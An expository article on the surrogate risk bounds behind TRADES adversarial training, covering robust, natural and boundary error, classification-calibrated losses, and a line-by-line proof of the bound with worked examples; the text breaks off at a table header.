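# The surrogate risk bounds behind TRADES adversarial training

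## Robust error, surrogate losses and consistency

TRADES is a method for training classifiers, mostly image classifiers, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change the predicted label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* and used it to win the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions. It is a form of adversarial training, a family of defences that train on worst-case altered inputs. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this family as widely used, with extensions to vision-language models and large language models. The TRADES training loss is modelled on a theorem that gives an upper bound on a classifier's error under attack. How much the theorem justifies the method depends on how several errors and risks are related, so their exact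 definitions matter.

In the usual model of an attack, the attacker may replace an input x with any x′ within distance ε of x in some chosen norm. These points form the ε-ball B(x, ε). On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common choice is ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm, which lets every colour value of every pixel shift by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A change of that size is hard to see but greatly reduces accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 defended models for this setting. The most robust one classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under a standard battery of attacks, and a stronger attack could only lower the second figure. The best ordinary model, trained without any defence against attacks, reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

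### The errors and their lowest possible values

The theory behind TRADES covers two classes. An input X and its label Y, either +1 or −1, come from an unknown distribution. A score function f assigns a real number to every input, and the sign of that number is the predicted label. The natural error is the probability of a mistake on an unaltered input:

R_nat(f) = Pr[ sign f(X) ≠ Y ].

The robust error is the probability that the attacker can produce a mistake:

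R_rob(f) = Pr[ sign f(X′) ≠ Y for some X′ in B(X, ε) ].

The second formula still uses the label of the original input. Since the attacker may leave the input unchanged, R_rob(f) is never smaller than R_nat(f), and the two are equal when ε = 0. The difference between them is the boundary error, which comes from inputs that f classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

Even the best classifier makes mistakes if the labels are noisy. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label +1. If η(x) = 0.8, predicting +1 is wrong 20% of the time and predicting −1 is wrong 80% of the time. The best prediction at x is therefore the sign of 2η(x) − 1, and a classifier that makes this prediction everywhere is a Bayes classifier. Its error, the natural Bayes error R*_nat, is the average of min{η(X), 1 − η(X)}.

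The counterpart under attack is R*_rob, the infimum of the robust error over all classifiers, and a classifier that attains it is an adversarial Bayes classifier. Its existence is not obvious, because a sequence of classifiers might approach R*_rob without any classifier attaining it. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, proved existence when at least one of the two classes has a probability density. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, later proved it without requiring a density.

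The classifiers that minimise natural and robust error can be quite different. For example, suppose a distribution has only two inputs, a and b, less than ε apart. Input a occurs 60% of the time and always has label +1, while b occurs 40% of the time and always has label −1. The Bayes classifier labels both correctly, so its natural error is 0, but its robust error is 100% because the attacker can turn either input into the other. Always predicting +1 gives the lowest possible robust error, 40%, so R*_nat = 0 and R*_rob = 0.4. If the two frequencies were swapped, the best robust prediction at a would become −1, even though a would still always have label +1. An adversarial Bayes classifier's prediction at an input therefore depends on the probability of nearby inputs.

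### Why training uses a surrogate loss

Both errors are averages of the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Minimising such an average is NP-hard in general, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and this is true even when ε = 0. Gradient descent does not help either, because the 0-1 loss is a step function. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the gradient gives no direction in which to change the parameters.

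Training therefore minimises a surrogate loss φ, a function of the margin Y·f(X). The margin is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the score f(X) moves further from zero on the correct side. Common choices of φ(α) are the hinge loss max{1 − α, 0} used by support vector machines, the exponential loss e^(−α) used by the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, and the logistic loss log₂(1 + e^(−α)). The surrogate risk, or φ-risk, is the average R_φ(f) = E φ(Y·f(X)), and R*_φ is its lowest value over all score functions.

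The obvious worry is that a low φ-risk might not bring a low error. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, settled the matter for ordinary classification by looking at one input at a time. Fix an input whose label is +1 with probability η, and suppose the classifier gives it the score α. The expected surrogate loss there is the conditional φ-risk,

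C_η(α) = η φ(α) + (1 − η) φ(−α).

The theory depends on two minima of this expression. H(η) is its lowest value over all scores α, and H⁻(η) is its lowest value over scores with α(2η − 1) ≤ 0, meaning scores that are zero or have the wrong sign. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) whenever η ≠ 1/2. In other words, whenever one label is more likely than the other, allowing only zero or wrong-signed scores makes the minimum strictly higher.

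A convex φ is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope there. The hinge, exponential and logistic losses all meet this condition. Bartlett and colleagues give an example of a convex, decreasing loss that does not. It equals e^(−2α) for negative margins and e^(−α) for positive ones, so it has a kink at 0. Because of the kink, a score of exactly 0 minimises the expected loss for any input with η between 1/3 and 2/3, so for these inputs minimising the loss does not determine which label is more likely.

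### The ψ-transform and the 2006 inequality

Calibration guarantees that mistakes cost something in surrogate loss. The ψ-transform measures how much. Mislabelling an input with label probability η adds θ = |2η − 1| to the error at that input: with η = 0.8, the error rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so θ = 0.6. The smallest surrogate price of that mistake is

ψ̃(θ) = H⁻((1 + θ)/2) − H((1 + θ)/2),

and ψ is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds ψ̃. For convex calibrated losses the two are the same, and the cheapest wrong-signed score is 0, which leaves ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

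The inequality of 2006 holds for every score function f and every distribution:

ψ(R_nat(f) − R*_nat) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ.

The left side contains the excess natural error, and the right side is the excess surrogate risk. The excess natural error is the average over all inputs of a quantity that equals |2η(X) − 1| where f disagrees with the Bayes classifier and zero elsewhere. Because ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that applying ψ to this average gives at most the average of ψ applied to the quantity at each input. Since ψ(0) = 0, only the inputs where f disagrees with the Bayes classifier contribute to the second average. At each of those inputs, ψ(|2η(X) − 1|) is at most H⁻(η(X)) − H(η(X)), which is at most f's excess conditional surrogate risk because f's score has the wrong sign. Averaging the excess conditional risk over all inputs gives the right side.

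The hinge loss makes the calculation easy. For scores between −1 and 1,

C_η(α) = η(1 − α) + (1 − η)(1 + α) = 1 + α(1 − 2η),

a straight line in α. Beyond 1 in either direction the cost only rises (or stays level, if the label is certain). If η > 1/2, the line slopes downwards and the minimum is at α = 1, where the cost is 2(1 − η). By symmetry H(η) = 2 min{η, 1 − η}. Among scores of zero or of the wrong sign the cheapest is α = 0, at a cost of 1. Putting η = (1 + θ)/2 gives H = 1 − θ, and so

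ψ(θ) = 1 − (1 − θ) = θ.

For the exponential loss, C_η(α) = η e^(−α) + (1 − η) e^α. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(2α) = η/(1 − η), so the best score is half the logarithm of the odds. Substituting it back gives H(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)). The cheapest wrong-signed score is again 0, at a cost of 1. With η = (1 + θ)/2 the product η(1 − η) equals (1 − θ²)/4, and

ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

Suppose training has brought the surrogate risk to within 0.02 of its minimum. Under the hinge loss the excess natural error is then at most 0.02, or two percentage points. Under the exponential loss the inequality reads 1 − √(1 − θ²) ≤ 0.02, so θ² ≤ 1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, and the excess error can be as large as 0.199, almost twenty points. To guarantee two points with the exponential loss, the excess surrogate risk would have to fall to about 0.0002. The same conversion for two other common losses falls in between:

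| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Bound on excess error when excess φ-risk is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max{1 − α, 0} | θ | 0.020 |
| Truncated quadratic | (max{1 − α, 0})² | θ² | 0.141 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + e^(−α)) | ½(1 − θ)log₂(1 − θ) + ½(1 + θ)log₂(1 + θ) | 0.166 |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.199 |

The hinge loss is not ten times better in practice, because an excess of 0.02 is not equally hard to reach under each loss and the bounds are for the worst distribution. The bounds are sharp in that sense, since Bartlett and colleagues proved that for every θ some distribution and score function come arbitrarily close to equality. Noisy labels can bring the exponential loss close to equality. If η = 0.6 at every input and f gives each one a score just below zero, f always predicts the less likely label. The excess error is then 0.2, while the excess surrogate risk is about 0.0202.

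The bound is much tighter when labels are less noisy. Massart's noise condition requires η(x) to stay at least some fixed distance from 1/2. For distributions that satisfy it, Frank (2025) states in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that the excess error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. If one label always has probability 0.9 or more, that constant for the exponential loss is 1/(1 − H(0.1)) = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.02 allows an excess error of at most 0.05 instead of 0.199.

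### Consistency

A surrogate loss φ is consistent if, for every distribution and every sequence of score functions f₁, f₂, …, the error R_nat(f_n) approaches its minimum R*_nat whenever the surrogate risk R_φ(f_n) approaches its minimum R*_φ. The 2006 inequality implies that every calibrated loss is consistent, because ψ(θ) is then zero only at θ = 0, so the excess error vanishes whenever the excess risk does. The converse also holds. If φ is not calibrated, there is a distribution concentrated on a single input and a sequence of score functions for which the surrogate risk approaches its minimum but the error does not.

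So a property of whole distributions and functions can be checked at a single input. This works because, when f can be any measurable function, its score at one input does not constrain its score at another. Minimising the conditional risk separately at each x therefore minimises the average loss, and R*_φ is the average of H(η(X)).

That freedom is an idealisation, because a neural network of fixed size cannot set its scores independently. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) argues that consistency over all measurable functions is not the relevant notion when learning uses a restricted hypothesis set H. H-consistency is the corresponding guarantee for a restricted set.

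Consistency is also a statement about limits, so it does not guarantee that the more accurate of two imperfect classifiers has the lower surrogate risk. Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs with certain labels. One classifier gets all ten right with a margin of 0.1, for a hinge risk of 0.9 and no errors. Another gets nine right with a margin of 1 and one wrong with a margin of −1, for a lower hinge risk of 0.2 but an error of 10%. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved that the only losses that always rank classifiers in the same order as the error are positive multiples of the 0-1 loss, with or without a constant shift for each label.

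Zhang and colleagues count an error whenever f(X)·Y ≤ 0, so a score of exactly zero is wrong for both labels. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) shows that under this convention no convex loss would be consistent, not even in ordinary classification. Suppose there is a single input whose two labels are equally likely. The score 0 minimises any convex loss but has an error of 1, while always predicting either label has an error of 1/2. Defining sign(0) as one fixed label solves the problem. Bartlett and colleagues use −1 and note that either label would work, as long as it is fixed.

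### What the adversary changes

The direct way to carry surrogates over to robust error is to take the worst surrogate loss in the ε-ball. The adversarial surrogate risk is

R_φ^ε(f) = E [ max over X′ in B(X, ε) of φ(Y·f(X′)) ].

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulated the corresponding training problem as a saddle point problem. In this method, now the standard form of adversarial training, an inner maximisation searches for an altered input with a high loss, and an outer minimisation adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that loss. The adversarial surrogate risk is also an upper bound on the robust error if φ is at least 1 for every margin of zero or less, as it is for all the losses in the table.

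With an attacker present, the hinge loss can't be minimised separately at each input. In the example with the two neighbours a and b, ordinary hinge training would set f(a) = 1 and f(b) = −1 and reach zero loss. Under attack, the loss at a depends on the lower of the two scores and the loss at b on the higher, so raising f(a) above f(b) doesn't reduce the loss at a and increases the loss at b. The best choice is a score of 1 at both inputs, which gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. This equals H(0.6) because the attacker has in effect merged two inputs with certain labels into one input with a noisy label.

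Checking a single input cannot reveal this. Meunier and colleagues show that the lowest conditional risk at a single input x is the same with or without an attacker, because the attacker cannot change a score that is constant on the ball around x. But the balls around a continuous stretch of inputs overlap, so a score that is constant on each ball is constant along the whole stretch. The scores that are best for each input separately are then incompatible, and the sum of the pointwise minima no longer gives the minimum of the risk.

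Consistency under attack therefore needs its own definition. A surrogate is adversarially consistent if, for every distribution, every sequence that drives R_φ^ε to its minimum also drives R_rob to R*_rob. Ordinary calibration is necessary for this but not sufficient, and Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. The adversarial surrogate risk compares the altered input's score with the true label, whereas TRADES minimises the surrogate loss on the clean input plus a penalty for disagreement between the altered and clean inputs' scores.

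## Splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error

The two parts of the TRADES objective correspond to the two parts of the robust error, natural error and boundary error. Zhang and colleagues define the boundary error directly, as a probability of its own:

R_bdy(f) = Pr[ f(X)·Y > 0 and f(X)·f(X′) ≤ 0 for some X′ in B(X, ε) ].

The condition f(X)·Y > 0 means that the prediction at X is correct, and f(X)·f(X′) ≤ 0 means that some point in the ball has a score of zero or of the opposite sign. The boundary neighbourhood is the set of all inputs with such a point in their ball, whether or not they are classified correctly. If f is continuous, these are the inputs within ε of a point where f equals zero, because a score that changes sign along a line must pass through zero. A score that jumps from −1 to 1 has no zeros, so only the sign condition gives the right set.

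### The identity and its proof

For every score function f,

R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f).

Zhang and colleagues state this without proof, but the proof is short. Take one input x with label y. There are three cases:

- f is wrong at x. This is a natural error, and also a robust error because the attacker can leave x as it is. It isn't a boundary error, which requires a correct prediction at x.
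- f is right at x and gives every point in the ball the same label. No error of any kind occurs.
- f is right at x and gives some x′ in the ball a different label. That label differs from y, so this is a robust error and a boundary error, but not a natural error.

In each case the number of robust errors (0 or 1) equals the number of natural errors plus the number of boundary errors. Averaging over the distribution gives the identity. The identity holds even though a zero score counts as wrong for both labels, because if f(x)·y > 0, then f(x) and y have the same sign, so f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0 exactly when f(x′)·y ≤ 0.

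The decomposition holds for any data distribution, whether it has a density or consists of a few points, and the labels may be noisy. It doesn't require f to be continuous, accurate or trained in any particular way. The ball can be replaced by any set of allowed changes that contains x itself. The decomposition also works with more than two classes, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) uses it for multi-class predictions.

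Since the identity holds for a test set as well, subtracting the natural error from the robust error gives the boundary error of any published model. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 that differed in the weight on the TRADES penalty, and attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Their accuracies imply these errors:

| Weight on the penalty | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
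|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.36% | 39.50% | 50.86% |
| 6 | 15.08% | 28.31% | 43.39% |

The higher weight raised natural error by 3.7 points and lowered boundary error by 11.2 points. The boundary errors are lower limits, since a stronger attack might find changes that this one missed. Boundary error is still the larger part of robust error for current defences. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has a natural error of 6.4% and a boundary error of at least 18.3%.

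### Boundary error is not the probability of the neighbourhood

The boundary error includes only the inputs in the boundary neighbourhood that f classifies correctly. The natural error already includes the misclassified inputs there, so the boundary error can be smaller than the probability that an input lies in the neighbourhood. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) draws a related distinction between two definitions of adversarial risk. Its "prediction change" risk compares f's answer at the altered input with f's answer at the original, so it equals the probability of the neighbourhood. Its "corrupted instance" risk compares f's answer at the altered input with the original's true label, so it equals the robust error.

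Every input in the neighbourhood is a robust error, whatever its label. The classifier gives both labels somewhere in the ball, and one of them must be wrong. Suppose an input in the neighbourhood has label +1 with probability 0.8. If f predicts +1 there, the input contributes 0.2 to the natural error and 0.8 to the boundary error. If f predicts −1, the contributions are 0.8 and 0.2. The total is 1 either way. As long as an input stays in the neighbourhood, a more accurate prediction there only moves error from one term to the other. This gives a second exact formula:

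R_rob(f) = Pr[X in the neighbourhood] + Pr[X outside the neighbourhood and misclassified].

The probability of the neighbourhood depends on f and on where the inputs lie, but not on their labels, so it is often easier to analyse than the boundary error. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use it for this reason under the name "boundary susceptibility probability". Let S be the excess natural error plus the probability of the neighbourhood:

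S = R_nat(f) − R*_nat + Pr[X in the neighbourhood].

They prove that, for every classifier and every distribution,

½·S ≤ R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ S.

Their proof again works input by input. Outside the neighbourhood the attacker has no effect, so the excess robust error equals the excess natural error. Inside it the robust error is 1, and subtracting the unavoidable natural error min{η, 1 − η} leaves an excess between ½ and 1. The factor of ½ is necessary because S can count an input twice. If an input in the neighbourhood has only one possible label and f gets it wrong, it adds 1 to the excess robust error but 2 to S, 1 for the mistake and 1 for lying in the neighbourhood.

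### The striped example

Zhang and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show how much natural error and boundary error can differ. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width ε. The labels alternate from stripe to stripe, starting with −1, and have no noise. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes, five of each label.

The Bayes classifier follows the stripes exactly, so its natural error is 0. But every input, except a few points with probability zero, lies less than ε from a stripe of the other label, so the whole interval is in the neighbourhood of the decision boundary. A classifier that always predicts +1 has no decision boundary and is wrong on half the inputs.

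| | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

No classifier has a robust error below 1/2 here. Each input x in a negative stripe can be paired with the input x + ε in the positive stripe to its right. The point halfway between them is in both balls, so whichever label f gives it is wrong for one of the two inputs, and f makes a robust error on at least one input in each pair. Always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 both achieve 1/2, so both are adversarial Bayes classifiers.

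The conflict is this severe only because the stripes are just as wide as the distance the attacker can move an input. If the stripes are still 0.1 wide but the attacker can move inputs by only 0.01, the attacker can cause errors only in an interval of length 0.02 around each of the nine edges between stripes. The Bayes classifier's robust error is then 18%, well below the constant classifier's 50%.

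A milder conflict remains when the label probability varies smoothly. Zhang, Peng and Yang studied how low a method that learns from n examples can get its robust error, in the worst case over a class of such distributions, while keeping its excess natural error under a cap. Loosening a moderately tight cap lowers the achievable robust error, but only up to a point. In one case, with one-dimensional input and ε = n^(−1/2), the best achievable excess of robust error over R*_nat shrinks like n^(−3/8), but only like n^(−1/3) if the method must also learn at the best possible rate for natural error. The ratio between the two grows like n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 for a million examples if constants are ignored.

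### What happens when the terms have different weights

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a user might weight the two terms differently, to favour accuracy or robustness. With a weight β on the boundary error, the user minimises R_nat(f) + β·R_bdy(f). On the stripes, this sum equals β for the Bayes classifier and 1/2 for the constant one. The Bayes classifier therefore has the lower value if β < 1/2, the constant classifier has the lower value if β > 1/2, and the two tie at β = 1/2. Zhang and colleagues describe the same two extremes for the binary TRADES objective, whose minimiser tends to the Bayes classifier as λ → ∞ and to the constant one as λ → 0.

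The weighted sum is in general no longer the robust error, because

R_nat(f) + β·R_bdy(f) = R_rob(f) + (β − 1)·R_bdy(f).

The extra term vanishes for every f only if β = 1. When β is below 1, a failure under attack counts less than an ordinary mistake. For example, with β = 0.4 the Bayes classifier beats the constant one on the stripes, even though an attacker can defeat the Bayes classifier on every input. When β is above 1, a correct prediction within the neighbourhood incurs a penalty of β and a wrong one a penalty of only 1, so the objective is lower when predictions there are wrong.

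Giving boundary error more weight than natural error can favour a classifier that is less accurate and no more robust. Suppose inputs are uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, with label −1 to the left of 0 and +1 to the right, and let ε = 0.05. A classifier that switches from −1 to +1 at 0 has no natural error. Its boundary error, the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the switch, is 10%. If the switch moves to 0.05, the classifier is wrong between 0 and 0.05 and the boundary error comes only from inputs between 0.05 and 0.1, so the two errors are 5% each. The robust error is 10% in both cases. But with β = 6, the natural error plus β times the boundary error is 0.60 for the first classifier and 0.05 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.35 for the second. This result doesn't carry over directly to the weight of 6 common in TRADES training, because that weight multiplies a surrogate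 penalty instead of the boundary error.

### Boundary error as a perimeter

A line of work in geometric analysis arrived at the same decomposition from another direction. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, describe a classifier by the set A of inputs that it labels +1, and prove that

robust error = natural error + ε·Per_ε(A),

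where Per_ε(A) is

(1/ε)·( Pr[Y = −1, X outside A, dist(X, A) < ε] + Pr[Y = +1, X in A, dist(X, Aᶜ) < ε] )

and Aᶜ is the set of inputs labelled −1. The formula adds up the data in two strips of width ε, one on each side of the decision boundary. In the strip outside A only negative examples count, and in the strip inside A only positive ones. These are the examples that the classifier gets right, so ε·Per_ε(A) is the boundary error with one technical difference. Bungert and colleagues use open balls, so an input exactly ε from the other side is safe, whereas Zhang and colleagues use closed balls.

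Dividing the boundary error by ε gives a kind of perimeter. The area of a thin strip is roughly its length times its width, so dividing by the width leaves a length, weighted by how much data lies along it. This perimeter is "nonlocal" because it depends on everything within ε of the boundary, not just the boundary itself.

Unlike an ordinary perimeter, this perimeter also depends on the labels. In the example with ε = 0.05, the classifier that switches at 0 has a perimeter of 0.10/0.05 = 2, and the shifted one has a perimeter of 1. If all the true labels were reversed, the classifier that switches at 0 would be wrong everywhere and its perimeter would be 0. Bungert and Stinson (2024) point out in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* that the perimeter can be zero even for a set whose ordinary perimeter is infinite. A low perimeter therefore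 doesn't indicate a simple or robust classifier unless the natural error is also low.

This dependence on labels fades as ε shrinks if the densities of the two classes are continuous. Near a boundary point where the label is +1 with probability η, the boundary error includes a share η of the inputs in the inner strip and a share 1 − η of those in the outer strip. These shares add up to 1 for any η, so for a smooth boundary and small ε the boundary error is about half the probability of the neighbourhood. Bungert and Stinson prove that the nonlocal perimeter Gamma-converges to an ordinary perimeter that weights each piece of the boundary by the density of inputs there. Gamma-convergence is designed so that minimisers converge to minimisers. Under suitable conditions, it follows that if several Bayes classifiers exist, robust classifiers approach one with the smallest weighted perimeter as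 ε goes to zero.

*On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows how fast the adversarial Bayes classifier approaches the Bayes classifier as ε shrinks, when there is only one Bayes classifier. For a fixed distribution, the result requires continuous class densities whose difference changes sign at a definite rate across the Bayes boundary. Within any bounded region, the adversarial Bayes classifier then lies within a constant times √ε of the Bayes classifier, or within a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. An earlier bound by two of the three authors was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, d is 3,072, so at ε = 0.01 that expression is about 0.998 and the bound would give almost no information.

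The stripes don't contradict this result, because their labels jump and their width changes with ε. The finite-sample result is much less useful for images, because it requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3, which is more than any image dataset could contain.

### When the penalised problem equals the worst-case problem

The perimeter form also reveals a convex structure. Bungert and colleagues prove that the perimeter is submodular, which means that

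Per_ε(A ∪ B) + Per_ε(A ∩ B) ≤ Per_ε(A) + Per_ε(B).

The natural errors of the four sets satisfy the same relation with equality. So if A and B both have the lowest possible robust error, their union and intersection do too.

Submodularity also makes it possible to extend the perimeter to soft classifiers u, which give each input a number between 0 and 1. The extension is the nonlocal total variation TV_ε(u), the integral of the perimeters of the sets {u ≥ t} over all thresholds t. For a negative example, ε·TV_ε counts how far u can rise within the ball, and for a positive example how far it can fall. With labels coded as y = 0 and y = 1, minimising

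E|u(X) − Y| + ε·TV_ε(u)

is a convex problem, and thresholding any solution gives an adversarial Bayes classifier. The convexity is in u, which may be any function, so it doesn't make the training of a neural network convex.

This penalised objective equals the worst-case risk for the absolute loss |u − y|, which is the 0-1 loss for hard classifiers, because the absolute loss is linear in u for each label. If an attacker can raise u from 0.1 to 0.5 on a negative example, the loss and the total variation both rise by 0.4. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, rises by 0.59 in that case and by 1.61 if u goes from 0.5 to 0.9, although the total variation rises by 0.4 both times. For such a loss, the difference between the worst-case risk and the ordinary risk is still a penalty on changes in the loss, but it no longer has a clear geometric meaning.

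In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) accept this mismatch and study the total-variation penalty with other losses, as a variant of adversarial training. They prove that two-layer networks trained with weight decay approach a function with the lowest ordinary risk as the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate. Among functions with that risk, the limit has the smallest sum of an average gradient norm and a measure of complexity. In experiments with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, the penalty gave results very similar to those of standard adversarial training, with slightly better robust accuracy.

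Such objectives are also hard to optimise exactly, because the maximum over the ball is not differentiable everywhere. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, take a first step by rewriting the total variation of a continuous u as a maximum over random walks that move each input by at most ε. For a fixed random walk, the expression is linear in u. Image-denoising algorithms use a similar form of the classical total variation.

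Lunk and colleagues call their objective very similar to TRADES, but their total variation penalty uses the true label to decide whether a rise or a fall in the score counts. The TRADES penalty compares the clean and altered scores without using the label, so its 0-1 counterpart is the probability that an input lies in the neighbourhood of the decision boundary, whether or not it is classified correctly. Adding that probability to the natural error counts the misclassified inputs in the neighbourhood twice.

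## The upper bound and the sense in which it is tight

The TRADES bound has a term for natural error and a term for the probability of the boundary neighbourhood, and it replaces both with surrogate losses. Zhang and colleagues state it as their Theorem 3.1. Let φ be a classification-calibrated loss that is never negative and has φ(0) ≥ 1. Then for every measurable score function f, every distribution and every λ > 0,

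R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ) + E [ max over X′ in B(X, ε) of φ( f(X)·f(X′)/λ ) ].

The left side is the robust error minus the natural Bayes error R*_nat, not minus R*_rob. The first term on the right, the natural term, bounds the excess natural error in terms of the excess surrogate risk on clean inputs.

The second term, the penalty, depends on the product f(X)·f(X′), which is positive if the clean and altered inputs get the same label and negative if they get different ones. The penalty is therefore an ordinary surrogate loss at X′, with the classifier's score at X in place of the true label. The number λ sets the scale, so with the hinge loss, an input adds nothing to the penalty once the product is at least λ everywhere in its ball.

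### The proof, line by line

The proof starts from the decomposition of robust error. Subtracting R*_nat from both sides gives

R_rob(f) − R*_nat = ( R_nat(f) − R*_nat ) + R_bdy(f),

which is exact. The three inequalities that follow each give something away.

**The ψ-transform.** The 2006 inequality bounds ψ of the excess natural error, so ψ has to be inverted to get a bound on the error itself:

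R_nat(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R*_φ ).

Bartlett and colleagues note that ψ can be inverted when the loss is calibrated. In that case ψ is convex, zero at 0 and positive everywhere else, so it is strictly increasing. The excess surrogate risk can be larger than ψ(1), and ψ⁻¹ is undefined for such values. Setting ψ⁻¹ to 1 for them is safe, because an excess error can't be more than 1.

How much this step loses depends on the loss function and the labels. For the hinge loss, ψ⁻¹ is the identity, but the loss is still positive for correct predictions with a margin below 1. For the exponential loss, ψ⁻¹(u) = √(2u − u²), which is much larger than u when u is small. This conversion is needed only for noisy labels. If the labels are certain, so that R*_nat = 0, Frank shows that the excess error is at most R_φ(f)/φ(0) for any non-increasing loss that tends to zero and has φ(0) > 0. The theorem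 uses ψ⁻¹ in both cases because it has to hold for every distribution.

**The dropped condition.** The proof now drops the boundary error's requirement that the prediction be correct:

R_bdy(f) ≤ Pr[ X in the neighbourhood ].

Because of this step, the bound counts misclassified inputs in the neighbourhood twice. This carries over to the training method. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) criticises TRADES for pushing the classifier's outputs on each clean input and its altered version together, even when it misclassifies the clean input.

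, whether or not the classifier gets the clean input right.

**The indicator.** An input is in the neighbourhood exactly when some product f(X)·f(X′) in its ball is zero or negative, and dividing by a positive λ doesn't change the sign. So the probability of the neighbourhood is the average of an indicator, which is 1 if f(X)·f(X′)/λ ≤ 0 for some X′ in the ball and 0 otherwise. Replacing the indicator with φ gives the penalty:

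Pr[ X in the neighbourhood ] ≤ E [ max over X′ in B(X, ε) of φ( f(X)·f(X′)/λ ) ].

Replacing the indicator with the surrogate loosens the bound whether the product is negative or positive. Inside the neighbourhood, where the indicator is 1, most surrogates exceed 1 when the product is negative. The surrogate is also positive outside the neighbourhood, where the indicator is 0, if the product is small compared with λ.

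### Two gaps in the stated conditions

The last inequality requires φ to be at least 1 at every argument of zero or less, but the theorem assumes this only at zero. That assumption is enough for a convex calibrated loss, which has a negative slope at 0 and lies above its tangent there, so it is at least φ(0) at every negative argument. It is also enough for any non-increasing loss, such as the sigmoid.

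The theorem as stated can fail for other losses. Bartlett and colleagues give an example of a calibrated loss which, divided by four, we call φ. It equals 1 for arguments of zero or less, except at −1, where it is 0.75, and 0 for positive arguments, except at 1, where it is 0.5. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely inputs less than ε apart, with certain and opposite labels, and f gives every input a score of 2 or −2, with the correct sign at these two. The robust error is 1 and R*_nat is 0. The clean loss is φ(2) = 0, so the natural term is 0. With λ = 4, the product of two scores divided by λ is always 1 or −1, so the penalty is 0.75. The theorem's upper bound is therefore 0.75, which is below the robust error.

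The repair is to require φ to be an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) states this condition explicitly for a later bound on robust error. Bartlett and colleagues proved that any calibrated loss meets it after multiplication by a suitable constant. The constant cancels in the natural term, because ψ grows by the same factor as φ, but it multiplies the penalty. The logistic loss is written with a base-2 logarithm for the same reason, since with the natural logarithm its value at zero is only 0.69, below the required 1.

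The other gap comes from counting scores of exactly zero as wrong for both labels, which the 2006 inequality does not do. If a single input has equally likely labels and a score of 0, the excess surrogate risk of a convex loss and the boundary error are both 0, but R_rob(f) − R*_nat = 1 − ½ = ½. The intermediate bound (natural term plus boundary error) is therefore false. The final bound still holds because an input with a score of zero belongs to the neighbourhood and adds at least φ(0) ≥ 1 to the penalty.

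### A four-point example

An example on the real line shows the size of these losses. Let f(x) = x and ε = 1, and let the input be −3, −0.5, 0.5 or 3 with probability ¼ each. The label is the sign of the input, so the classifier makes no natural errors. The attacker can push the two inner points across zero but not the two outer ones, so the robust error is 0.5. Both R*_nat and R*_φ are 0.

With the hinge loss, the clean loss is 0 at the outer points and 0.5 at each inner point, so R_φ(f) = 0.25. Since ψ⁻¹ is the identity, the natural term is also 0.25.

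In the penalty term, the attacker minimizes the product of the scores at the original and perturbed points. Moving from 0.5 to −0.5 gives a product of −0.25 and a loss of 1 + 0.25/λ. Moving from 3 to 2 gives a product of 6 and a loss of max{1 − 6/λ, 0}. By symmetry, the negative points have the same losses. At λ = 1 the losses are 1.25 and 0, and the penalty is their average, 0.625. Adding the bound's other term, 0.25, gives 0.875.

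| λ | Natural term | Penalty | Bound | Robust error |
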